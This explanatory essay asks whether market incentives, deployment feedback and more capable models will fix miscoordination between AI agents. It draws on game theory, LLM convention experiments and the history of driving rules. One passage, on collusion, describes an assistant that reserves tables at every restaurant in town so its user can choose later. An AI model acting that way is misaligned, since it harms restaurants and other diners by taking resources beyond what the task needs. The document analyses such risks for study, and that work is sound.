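# Whether deployment feedback and market incentives will fix AI miscoordination

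## What does it mean for AI agents to miscoordinate, and why might the problem fix itself?

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal with little supervision, such as booking a trip, placing an order or driving a car. Agents from different companies increasingly have to deal with one another, and they can fail together even when they all have the same goal. This is called miscoordination. People had this problem long before computers, and the simplest case involves only two drivers who meet on a narrow road.

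Each driver can keep to the left or to the right. If both keep left they pass, and if both keep right they pass. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they end up nose to nose. Write 1 for getting past and 0 for failing to, with driver A's result first:

| | Driver B keeps left | Driver B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

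The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention around this game in 1969. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophy paper about the rules people adopt for dealing with their own future selves, presents it with the same payoffs and interpretation. The table has two stable outcomes, both left and both right, and nothing in it favours either one. In each, a driver who switched sides alone would do worse, so game theorists call both outcomes Nash equilibria.

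Suppose driver A thinks the oncoming car will keep left with probability *p*. Keeping left then scores *p* on average and keeping right scores 1 − *p*, so A should keep left whenever *p* is above one half. A British driver, who has seen nearly all of thousands of oncoming cars keep left, puts *p* close to 1, while a French driver puts it close to 0. If these two meet, both score 0, even though both want to get past and both reason correctly from good evidence. An inspector who watched either of them drive at home would find nothing to fix, because the problem arises only when the two meet.

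The two drivers lack a common convention, which is one of several workable patterns of behaviour that each person follows because the others do. Under Lewis's definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a pattern is a convention in a population when everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to. The people must also have roughly the same preferences, and each must want the pattern kept so long as nearly everyone keeps it. Some other pattern would have served as well. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The British driver and the French driver each belong to a population that meets these conditions, but the two of them together do not meet them.

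### The same goal, or nearly

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of AI agents by what the agents are trying to achieve. Under its definition, agents miscoordinate when they share a clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to reach it. This happens in common-interest settings, where all the agents rank the outcomes the same way. Two agents on a team that wins or loses together have a common interest, but two agents that each want a prize only one can win have opposed interests, even though their goals match.

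People seldom meet that standard, since even teammates care a little about who scores the winning point. Software can meet it exactly, because a designer can give two programs the same goal. The clearest case is when a single principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts) assigns several agents to one job. When agents have different principals, their goals usually match only approximately. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on the same road. Either might gain a few seconds by overtaking riskily, but both would lose so much in a crash that the difference between their goals hardly matters. It is much less clear how often the agents of rival companies come that close to sharing a goal.

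In a mixed-motive setting, the parties' interests partly overlap and partly clash. Hammond and colleagues call failure in these settings conflict. They use the word broadly, for any outcome where an alternative would have made at least one party better off and nobody worse off. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also several fishing fleets emptying a lake without meaning each other any harm.

The boundary between miscoordination and conflict is less clear than the definitions suggest. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a phone call drops, and each speaker would prefer that the other call back and pay for it. Each gets 2 for being called, 1 for calling, and 0 if both call or both wait. If both keep calling and getting a busy signal, they have failed much as the drivers did, by guessing wrongly about each other. But their interests differ slightly, so whether the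 failure counts as conflict or miscoordination depends on how much weight one gives that difference. Hammond and colleagues allow for this overlap. They accept that agents with slightly different goals can miscoordinate, and they list having several incompatible solutions among the causes of conflict. Research bodies tend to treat conflict as the more serious problem, but the overlap makes that ranking less clear-cut.

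### Strangers, and what talking can settle

Practicing together removes much of the difficulty, so researchers separately study zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must coordinate with a partner it has never met. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask what training method several designers should agree on if they build their agents separately and the agents will later have to work together in situations nobody can list in advance. Their motivating example is cars from several firms that meet in unfamiliar traffic. In an older research problem, ad hoc teamwork, an agent can learn its new partners' habits as it goes along, but the pure zero-shot case leaves no time for that.

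A small game shows why good training can make coordination worse. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and both get a point if they pull the same one. If they can't tell the levers apart, they match one time in ten. Now suppose a match on one of the levers is worth only 0.9 points. A player who still aims for the full point has nine identical levers to choose from and can expect about 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, and two players who both see this get 0.9 points every time. Hu and colleagues trained programs on this game in the usual way, by having each program play both sides. The programs earned the full point in training by learning a private convention, then failed completely with partners from separate training runs, who didn't share it.

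No option in the driving table stands out the way the odd lever does. Two strangers who know only the table can expect a payoff of 0.5, the same as if they each tossed a coin. To do better, they need something from outside the table, such as a road sign, a law, a shared history, or a conversation.

Machines that can exchange thousands of words in a second can still fail to coordinate, because message compatibility does not guarantee behavioural compatibility. Agents have message compatibility when they can connect, identify each other and exchange data. They have behavioural compatibility when their actions fit together once they interact, whatever messages they exchange. Two cars could have the first without the second if each sends a well-formed message that it will give way, but "give way" means pulling left in one car's software and pulling right in the other's.

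Existing protocols, the shared rules by which agents exchange messages, mostly deal with the first kind. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, compared 18 of them and found growing support for delivery and format but little for checking that both sides understand a request the same way. An agent told to book a flight to Springfield receives the instruction intact, but the protocol includes no procedure for asking which Springfield. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, likewise describe today's protocols as scaffolding that does not guarantee compatible behaviour. In one of their examples, a joint task halts halfway and the protocols have no built-in way to undo the database changes the agents have already made.

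### The ambulance experiment

Hammond and colleagues also tested the driving problem on language models. In their simulation, an emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a two-lane road, and the cars ahead have to clear a path. The researchers further trained two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on questions and answers about traffic rules. One copy learned American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other learned the researchers' version of Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A third model, which could process images, turned each road scene into a written description. Each driver model then used that description to choose an action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping the same speed. The two had no chance to agree on a side first. A run counted as a failure if their moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

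With unmodified GPT-3.5 models, 2 of 40 runs failed (5 per cent), compared with 31 of 40 (77.5 per cent) with the American and Indian versions. Each modified model did what it was trained to do, and testing either one only among drivers that followed the same rules would not have revealed the clash.

These numbers show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how common it is. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the researchers tuned the two versions to differ, so a high rate of clashes was almost guaranteed. A car maker, by contrast, would presumably fit its software to the country where the car is driven. Hammond and colleagues call the experiment simple and warn that it may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous steering. The low figure also calls for caution, because it comes from pairing a model with a copy of itself, a much easier partner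 than a rival company's product. Newer models can clash without being tuned to differ. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, report that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lost a signalling game because they settled on opposite conventions. Each model's written reasoning treated its own convention as the usual or natural one.

### Why the problem might fix itself

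Many people who accept all this still expect the problem to fix itself. They rely on three separate arguments, which they often present as one.

One argument is about profit. A firm that buys a purchasing agent wants it to close deals with whatever agents its suppliers run, so an agent that handles those deals badly will lose customers to one that doesn't. There may also be a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or products compatible with it. On this argument, companies will pay for compatibility because it helps them sell their products. They don't need an accident to prompt them, and the agents don't need to be especially clever, since the companies could agree on a rule and build it in.

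Another argument is about feedback. Companies release a system, see what fails, change it and release it again, a cycle known as iterative correction. Miscoordination looks like a good candidate for this. Failures such as a blocked ambulance or a botched order are visible, and nobody involved wanted them, so nobody has a reason to defend the behaviour that caused them. The argument can hold even where compatibility earns a company nothing, provided that somebody, such as a regulator or an insurer, collects reports of the failures and insists on fixes. But the failures have to happen first, and people have to notice and understand them.

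The last argument is that more capable agents should communicate better and predict their partners' actions more accurately. In a common-interest setting, even a little communication helps a lot. Hammond and colleagues point out that one agent can announce what it will do and the rest can act accordingly, since none of them has a motive to lie or deviate. An agent that can tell from a partner's first moves which convention the partner follows may not need the announcement. If this is right, the problem shrinks with each generation of models, even if no one tries to solve it.

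The payoff table supports all three. Once two drivers have settled on a side, neither gains by switching, so no one has to enforce the choice. Somebody has to find a convention and spread it, but self-interest then keeps it in place, which makes this problem easier to solve than most social problems.

In their survey, Hammond and colleagues also think it reasonable to expect that miscoordination problems "will tend to be addressed" as AI systems become generally more capable, though the problems may still pose risks in the near term. They contrast this with conflict and with collusion, their term for unwanted cooperation between agents. In those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want, and this tension "may in fact lead to worse outcomes as general AI capabilities improve". One of their milder examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town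 so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. A more capable assistant would do this faster, whereas drivers gain nothing from a collision, however capable they are.

That expectation rests on capability alone. Hammond and colleagues don't mention profit or learning from accidents when they state it, so it doesn't support those two arguments. Any of the three arguments could be wrong even if the other two were right. Agents might become excellent at understanding their partners while companies saw no profit in compatibility. Or companies might badly want compatibility but never see the failures that would show them what to change.

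Critics have four main replies. Some failures may be too rare for anyone to learn from them in time. Others may happen too fast. Hammond and colleagues hope communication will help agents coordinate, but they make an exception for split-second decisions, which leave no time to exchange messages. Many agents may also fail at once from a shared cause, such as the same underlying model. When the agents of two companies fail together, it may be unclear which company should change its product.

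## How can repeated encounters lead agents to compatible behaviour?

Suppose two companies make delivery robots for hospitals, and their robots meet at narrow doorways. One company's robots let the robot coming out go first, and the other's let the robot going in go first. Either rule works among robots of the same make. When the two makes meet, both robots either drive into the doorway or stand and wait, depending on which make is coming out.

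If the feedback argument is right, this mismatch should not last. Nurses see two robots blocking a door and complain. An engineer reads the logs and finds that each robot was waiting for the other. One company changes its rule in the next software update, and the change lasts because neither company would gain by undoing it.

The repair needs no enforcement, just as drivers need none to keep to the same side of the road, so the engineers can move on to the next mismatch. The failures are also unusually informative because there are only two workable rules, so each company can infer from a single jam which one the other uses.

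The engineers may not need to understand the cause. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges describes two AI labs whose early systems interact badly for reasons neither lab can explain. Each lab separately tinkers with its algorithms, release after release, until the systems interact well, and the compatibility carries over to the far more powerful systems they build later. This requires repeated releases and a working feedback mechanism. Torges suspects that its chances also depend heavily on how fast and how continuously AI develops. If progress is slow and continuous, new systems will resemble the ones that failed and the old fixes should still apply, but they might not after a sudden jump.

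Torges presents this as a possibility, and thinks coordination is less likely when developers don't know they have a problem. The essay is mainly about systems that bargain over partly opposed goals, where each side may tolerate failure for a while, hoping the other gives in. The robot makers have no reason to hold out, since neither cares which rule they adopt.

### When both sides fix the problem at once

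Even so, trial and error can stall when both companies try to fix the mismatch at once. Suppose they release updates on the same dates, neither knows what the other plans, and each switches its rule with probability *p* at each release until the mismatch ends. The robots become compatible only if exactly one company switches. The chance that the first switches and the second doesn't is *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely, so the companies align with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) at each release. The average wait is therefore 1/[2*p*(1 − *p*)] releases.

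| Chance of switching per release | Average wait if both may switch | Average wait if one stays put |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6 releases | 10 releases |
| 0.5 | 2 releases | 2 releases |
| 0.9 | 5.6 releases | 1.1 releases |
| 0.99 | 50.5 releases | 1.01 releases |

Two companies that nearly always change their rules after a failure take as long to align as two that hardly ever do, because they keep switching at the same time, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping the same way. With a release every three months, raising *p*, the probability that each company changes its rule after a failure, from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the average wait from six months to about seventeen. At *p* = 0.9, about one pair in seven would still be mismatched after ten releases.

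The last column shows how a leader removes the problem. When one company keeps its behaviour fixed, the other's eagerness to adapt helps. Torges makes the same point about games in which players take turns. The second player sees what the first has done and adapts, because it has nothing to gain by doing otherwise. Companies could get the same effect by accident if they released their updates at different times.

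An announcement can also create a leader. If one company says it will keep its rule for the coming year, the other has good reason to believe it and switch. With a dozen companies, a standard works better, because those that already follow it know to keep their rule and the rest know to change theirs. But a leader doesn't help if the follower is slow to switch. At *p* = 0.1, the wait grows from 5.6 releases to 10, because only one company is now trying to change. Except for staggered releases, which happen by chance, these remedies also require companies to recognise a shared problem, which blind trial and error was supposed to make unnecessary.

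### Why the worse convention can win

Conventions can also form in large groups with no leader. Economists have studied many processes in which people adjust to what they have recently seen. *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (Mailath, 1998) concludes that in a range of settings this adjustment eventually brings a community to an equilibrium. This conclusion does not establish which equilibrium the community reaches when there are several.

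In 1993, the economist H. Peyton Young modelled how conventions can form among players who need little rationality and none of the common knowledge in Lewis's definition of a convention. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) describes the model. The game's history consists of the last *m* moves. Each player sees a random sample of *s* moves from the opponents' history and usually picks the best reply to that sample, but occasionally does something else by mistake. These mistakes sometimes move the population from one convention to another, when it would otherwise stay in the first one it reached. Young worked out which convention the population spends most of its time in.

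Suppose agents can place orders by two methods. Method A is fast but works only if both agents use it, while method B is slower and has a fallback:

| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent uses B** | 7 | 8 |

The numbers are the first agent's payoffs, and the partner's follow the same pattern. If a share *x* of the others use A, then A earns 10*x* on average and B earns 7*x* + 8(1 − *x*), or 8 − *x*. A is the better choice only when *x* is above 8/11, or about 73 per cent. An agent that thought both methods equally likely would expect 5 from A and 7.5 from B. Game theorists call B the risk-dominant convention, meaning the safer choice for an agent that has no idea what the others will do.

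Suppose each player samples ten past moves. If everyone uses A, three mistakes in one sample reduce A's share to 70 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the player switches to B. Others who sample the same stretch of history may follow. If everyone uses B, it takes eight mistakes in one sample for a player to switch to A. If one move in a hundred is a mistake, the chance that three particular moves are all mistakes is one in a million, and for eight particular moves it is one in ten thousand trillion. So as mistakes become rare, the population spends nearly all its time at B, although everybody would earn more at A. Young's proof covers games with two players and two options, provided that the history is long enough and the samples are large enough but cover no more than half of it.

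This result only partly supports the feedback argument. A population can reach a shared convention through ordinary experience, but it may settle on the worse one, and experience alone will then almost never change it.

Other learning rules give different results. In *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015), players can switch in groups, and the convention with the higher payoff wins. Companies can switch as a group by adopting a standard together. The 2015 paper also shows that Young's result need not hold in games with more than two options. In *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), the convention with the higher payoff also wins under a learning rule based on aspirations.

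### Conventions among copies of one model

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* that language models can form conventions without being told to. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, building each population from 24 copies of a single model. At each step, two randomly drawn agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters, with both choices and the points, but never mentioned a wider population, and agents received no reward for agreement across the group.

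Pairs seldom matched at first, but by about the fifteenth round the populations of three of the four models had each settled on a single name. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Populations also converged with 200 agents, and with 26 names to choose from.

These agents faced the robot makers' problem in an extreme form. In a version with only two names, a Llama 3.1 agent switched names after a mismatch 97.3 per cent of the time, and when both agents switch, they mismatch again. The reported probabilities imply that two such agents would match only about 5 per cent of the time if they met again straight after their first mismatch. After a second mismatch, each agent remembers two failures and no longer simply copies its partner. Their choices become much less predictable, and the chance of a match rises to about 53 per cent, which is enough to break the cycle.

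Chance alone did not determine which name the agents adopted. Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked the letters Q and M about equally often, but by the third encounter 56 per cent of their choices were M, and M then became the more likely convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, which a test of one agent in isolation would not have revealed.

The researchers then added committed agents, which always used the other name, to populations that had already converged. Depending on the model and the name, these agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population to overturn the convention. A comparable experiment with people had put the figure at about 25 per cent. Where the threshold is low, a few committed agents could therefore lead a population to a better convention or overturn a good one.

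Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have read about such experiments in training and reproduced the known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models, when asked, described the game as having only two players. A model following a memorised script would also have ignored the committed minority.

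That reply is fairly convincing, but copies of one model also start with the same leanings towards certain names. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ten usually formed conventions, largely because of these shared leanings. In a further test of eight models, Bin Tareaf gave each agent the names in its own shuffled order, as Flint Ashery and colleagues had done from the start. Seven still converged in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and the eighth failed to converge in one run out of three. Agents from rival companies may not start with shared leanings.

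### Agents from different makers

Practice among one company's agents could even make them less compatible with other companies' agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) simulated populations of agents choosing between the words "her" and "his", with each population running on one of four models. Populations based on Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi settled on "her", while those based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama settled on "his", even though single agents of the four models had shown nearly identical preferences. Larger populations reached their favoured word more reliably. If two companies each trained a large fleet to work smoothly with itself, each fleet's experience might give it strong evidence for a convention that the other fleet doesn't follow.

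When different models interact, they sometimes settle on one convention. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models in groups of 24 and gave each model its own meaningless starting label. Within each of seven model families, the most capable model's label won most often. In groups split evenly between a larger and a smaller Claude model, the larger one's label won 81 per cent of the time. A strong model's label can thus become the convention without anyone choosing that model as leader, even though the label is no better than the others. When three models of similar size were mixed, from the Gemma 4, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5 families, their labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of the runs respectively, which is close to chance.

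In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) found that some mixed groups of models stayed divided despite frequent contact. Agents in groups of ten tried to choose matching labels. Copies of Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, agreed in all 18 runs under one pairing method when they played only with each other. In one mixed group, however, the runs repeatedly ended with eight agents on one label and two on another, split by model family. Under each of three pairing methods, Yi agents saw a conflicting label from another family about a thousand times and adopted it at most 3 per cent of the time. The other agents adopted Yi's label at most 5.7 per cent of the time.

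The same experiments cast doubt on the claim that a fix will hold because nobody gains by leaving it. Groups of one mid-sized Qwen model reached full agreement in all 72 runs where they had a record of past encounters and could meet agents unlike themselves. Every run later lost that agreement at least once, and only 31 ended in agreement. A larger Qwen model lost agreement in 3 of 72 runs. The agents gained nothing by leaving, but the mid-sized model gave so much weight to the latest encounter that one stray label could disrupt the agreement. Payoffs therefore guarantee stability only when agents respond sensibly to them.

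The experiments used models that are small by current standards and only three runs for each mixed group and pairing method, so they are weak evidence of how often today's products would get stuck. The models' parameters also stayed fixed, but engineers who saw two products disagree repeatedly could retrain one of them, which is the kind of correction Torges has in mind. The experiments still show that exposure to failure is not enough unless the agents or their makers respond to it.

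People and AI agents can also hinder each other's coordination. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports on a game in which group members had to agree on shared descriptions. Compared with all-human groups, consensus was 8 per cent stronger when AI agents made up an eighth of the group, but 23.1 per cent weaker when they made up a third and 14.5 per cent weaker when they made up half. At the two higher proportions, people and agents tended towards different descriptions, and neither fully adapted to the other.

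How conventions form and change also depends on which agents meet. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents, using recorded response patterns from four models. When each agent could meet only four others, agreement took up to twelve times as long as when any agent could meet any other. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, a committed minority of 3 per cent was typically enough to overturn a convention if it occupied the hubs, but it had to reach 16 per cent if placed at random. A large online marketplace whose agent deals with everyone else's would occupy such a hub, so it might be able to set a convention easily, even a bad one.

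### What trial and error needs

The agents in these games learned under nearly ideal conditions. For trial and error to work as well on real products, five conditions have to hold:

- Failures are frequent. Agents in the 24-member populations had some 15 to 30 encounters each before they settled on a letter. A company whose robots jam once in ten years has almost nothing to learn from.
- Failures are visible. The game reported every mismatch at once, but if two purchasing agents misunderstand each other about a delivery date, nobody may notice for weeks.
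- Failures are survivable. A mismatch cost 50 points and play went on. A first failure that destroys a company, or kills people, teaches its lesson too late for them.
- Failures are attributable. Each agent saw both choices, whereas a company may have only its own logs. Somebody has to work out which behaviours clashed and who should change, or both companies may change at once.
- There is time to change. An agent could switch names at its next encounter, but a company has to build, test and release an update, and then wait to see whether it worked. Even the two eager robot makers needed more than a year on average, and their robots stayed otherwise the same throughout.

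## What does the history of driving rules show, and how far does it apply to AI agents?

Road traffic meets these conditions better than most human activities. Crashes are common and hard to overlook, most people survive them, and drivers can change their habits the same day. Driving is also an obvious example for people who expect miscoordination to fix itself. Early motoring was chaotic and deadly, but strangers now pass within a couple of metres of each other at high speed without thinking about it. If experience and self-interest made driving safer, perhaps they will do the same for AI agents.

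Whether that follows depends on which rules drivers worked out for themselves, which ones needed a government, and how long it all took.

### Custom picked a side

Americans kept to the right long before any law required it. In *On The Right Side of the Road*, a history for the US Federal Highway Administration, Weingroff (2023) reports the research of Albert Rose, the longtime unofficial historian of an earlier federal roads agency. Rose found that people on foot, on horseback and with ox teams mostly kept right from the earliest colonial settlements. Travellers with guns carried them in the crook of the left arm, so they were better placed to face a stranger if they kept right. The heavy Conestoga wagons that appeared around 1750 strengthened the habit. Their drivers rode or walked on the left of the team, so keeping right let them watch the gap to an oncoming wagon.

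Pennsylvania wrote the keep-right rule into a turnpike charter in 1792, New York applied it to all public highways in 1804, and by the Civil War travellers in every state kept right. On this account, a shared habit came first and the law mostly confirmed it, which is the pattern optimists about AI agents expect.

Custom did much less to align populations that seldom met. Britain kept left, and so did many of its former colonies. Parts of Austria drove on the left and others on the right for around 20 years, according to The Local, a news site. Young (2007) writes in *Social Norms* that different societies often solve the same coordination problem differently. While few vehicles crossed a border, a mismatch there did little harm, and nobody had much reason to remove it. By the time traffic grew, switching sides had become expensive.

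### Sweden changes sides

By the 1960s Sweden was the last country on the European mainland to drive on the left. Yet most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, like cars built for right-hand traffic, so the driver sat next to the kerb and had a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking.

Experience of driving on the left did not lead Swedes to switch to the right. In *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, Baldwin, an American highway official, dates the first bill on the subject to some 40 years before the switch. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent voted to stay on the left. Nor could the country have switched gradually, because everyone had to move at once. If a tenth of drivers had switched and drivers met at random, 18 per cent of meetings would have paired a driver keeping left with one keeping right. With half of them switched, the figure would have been 50 per cent.

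Growing contact with other countries changed the politicians' minds. About 1.5 million vehicles crossed the Swedish border in 1955, and officials expected 15 to 20 million in 1970. Crashes involving Swedish vehicles abroad and foreign vehicles in Sweden were rising faster than the number of crossings, and officials blamed the difference in rules. In May 1963 parliament voted by almost six to one to switch.

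Preparation for the switch took more than four years. Operators had to rebuild or replace about 7,000 buses with doors on the left. Road crews put up or replaced some 220,000 signs and altered about 800 traffic signals. They painted new white road markings beside the old yellow ones, and the authorities told drivers to follow the yellow until the day of the switch and the white from then on. Researchers used driving simulations to decide whether people should practise driving on the right beforehand. Drivers who switched to the right and then back to the left made more mistakes than drivers who had stayed on the left, so Sweden delayed practice until the day of the switch.

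Sweden made the switch at 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967. Most of the country stopped traffic for only five hours, but Stockholm stopped it for 28. Nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings to remind people which way to look. The estimated cost was more than 600 million kronor (about $120 million), or about 5 per cent of Sweden's annual spending on motor transport. Officials had put the cost of switching in 1943 at 16 million kronor. Inflation explains part of the difference, but Sweden also had many more vehicles, signs and junctions to convert by 1967.

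In the first two months after Sweden switched to driving on the right, fatal crashes ran well below the usual rate for the season and total crashes were about average. Injuries to cyclists and moped riders were higher than usual in the first few weeks. According to Popular Science, 1,077 people died on Swedish roads in 1967, compared with 1,313 in 1965. Yearly deaths later rose again, although deaths per car kept falling. The early figures are weak evidence about the effect of changing sides, because Sweden had also lowered its speed limits and people were probably taking extra care. Out of habit, the average driver slipped back to the left at least once, and about twice as many pedestrians as before looked the wrong way first.

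Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, estimated the lasting effect of Sweden's 1967 switch to driving on the right by comparing Sweden with other European countries. Usually, this kind of comparison finds a blend of countries that matches the country being studied before a change, then measures the gap between them afterwards. Roesel instead matched the blend to Sweden after 1967, when Sweden and the comparison countries all drove on the right in cars with the wheel on the left. The gap before 1967 then shows the harm from driving on the left. Roesel estimates that the switch cut the risk of crashes, injuries and deaths by about 30 per cent, and that an earlier switch would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966.

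Other changes may explain some of that 30 per cent. Baldwin records new rules for pedestrians, rebuilt junctions and stricter enforcement of right of way in the same year. Even if the true effect was half as large, Swedish drivers spent years under a worse convention that led to more deaths. They had strong reasons to avoid crashes and many crashes to learn from, but no driver could change the convention alone and most voters did not want to change it, so the switch required an act of parliament and a fixed date.

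### Rules that custom could not supply

Unlike the choice of which side to drive on, most road rules are not self-enforcing. A driver who speeds gets home sooner but may injure a pedestrian. A carmaker that leaves out a safety feature saves money on every car, while buyers and strangers suffer the injuries. Economists call harm to people who had no part in the decision an externality. In such cases, everyone can learn from experience what is wrong while the people responsible still have no reason to change.

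Local rules were also no longer enough. Herbert Hoover, in *Uniform Traffic Rules for United States Highways Is Great Need*, pointed out that three people in a township needed no traffic rules to keep out of each other's way. Cars had changed that, and drivers now crossed into states with different laws. As Secretary of Commerce, Hoover called the first national conference on road safety, which met in Washington in December 1924. By the end of that year, crashes had killed a total of about 140,000 Americans, based on yearly figures in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

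Transportation History's *1924* (2021) recounts that the delegates backed tougher licensing for new drivers and stricter enforcement of traffic laws. More than 900 people took part over two days, with participants from police departments, motoring organisations, the car industry, educational groups and civic associations. They had little evidence to work with. Twenty states did not require anyone to collect crash data, according to Roads & Bridges' *Not having impact*.

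A second conference, in March 1926, approved the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law for the states to adopt. The code combined the best features of existing state laws on registration, ownership papers, licensing and driving. Two decades of separate state experiments had given the drafters many tested rules to choose from. But the rules had not converged on their own, and somebody had to compare the results, write a common text and persuade legislatures to pass it.

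Another committee of the second conference set out to learn why crashes happened and concluded that this would be far harder than it had thought. In 1927 the Highway Research Board set up a permanent committee on the causes of accidents. Investigators struggled to determine what caused crashes even though the crashes themselves were easy to see.

Other parts of the system arrived one at a time. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927, so that drivers who hurt someone could pay for it. A national manual for signs and signals followed in 1935. The federal government began to set safety standards for cars themselves only after President Lyndon Johnson signed two safety acts on 9 September 1966 (Weingroff 2021, *A Moment in Time*), more than 60 years after Americans began dying in car crashes.

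### The price of learning

The death rate fell enormously over the century. The Federal Highway Administration publishes deaths alongside the distance people drove:

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 | 24.08 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 206 | 15.12 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 458 | 7.24 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 1,527 | 3.35 |
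| 2000 | 41,945 | 2,747 | 1.53 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |

Americans drove about 60 times as far in 2024 as in 1921, but only about three times as many died in crashes, so deaths per mile fell by roughly 95 per cent. The earliest rates are rough because nobody estimated mileage until 1923. For that year, the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles, and the government's table gives 21.02. That difference is small compared with the overall fall.

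Much of the improvement came before federal vehicle standards. The rate fell by 77 per cent in the 45 years to 1966 and by 78 per cent in the 58 years after it. This supports the optimists, because it suggests that drivers, carmakers, cities and states learned a great deal without federal orders. But government was still involved, since states and cities spent those decades licensing drivers, policing streets and building better roads. Progress had also stalled before the 1966 federal laws, with the rate rising from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966. It then fell every year for the next ten years. The timing fits the view that the laws helped, but we can't use it to separate their effect from everything else that changed.

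Yearly figures show that driving killed about 4.05 million people from 1900 to 2024, some 1.49 million of them before 1966. If every mile since 1900 had been as safe as a mile in 2024, about 1.8 million people would still have died. The remaining 2.2 million or so deaths, rather than the full total, are therefore a better measure of the lives lost while people learned to make driving as safe as it is now.

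Even that figure overstates the harm from learning to coordinate, because it includes crashes that involved no miscoordination, such as a drunk driver hitting a tree, and because part of the later improvement came from better hospitals and stronger cars. The learning is also not over. The U.S. death rate rose from 1.08 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021 before falling again, and the National Safety Council estimates that crashes in 2024 cost $559.3 billion.

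### Who had to give way

A falling death rate also doesn't show who changed their behaviour to bring it down. In the 1920s, much of the burden of changing fell on pedestrians. About two-thirds of the deaths and injuries involved pedestrians, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Herbert Hoover (1929-1933)*, and most of those who died were children or young people.

*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), a history of the word "jaywalker", describes an earlier time when pedestrians crossed where they liked, children played in the road, and most judges upheld their right to be there. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles per hour. Most people held drivers who went faster than a horse responsible for any harm they did. This arrangement was workable, but it kept cars slow, and speed was the main reason to own one.

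In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring cars to have a device that cut the engine at 25 miles per hour. The city's car businesses paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it overwhelmingly. Norton argues that the scare convinced the industry to change how people thought about streets. Carmakers and motoring clubs began teaching that roads were for vehicles and that pedestrians were responsible for their own safety.

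They also tried to influence how crashes were reported. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented all the major carmakers except Ford, sent newspapers blank forms for reporting crashes. It used the completed forms to decide who was to blame, then sent its statistics back for publication. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, who led the project, had already said that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. By November 1924 a New York traffic magistrate, Bruce Cobb, was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame 70 to 90 per cent of accidents on jaywalking.

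Los Angeles put the new idea into law with a traffic code that took effect in January 1925. A commission dominated by car interests had hired a young researcher, Miller McClintock, to draft it. On downtown streets, the code confined pedestrians to crosswalks and made them obey signals. Police at first enforced it by blowing whistles at offenders so that bystanders would laugh at them. With the car industry's support, the code became a model for cities across the country.

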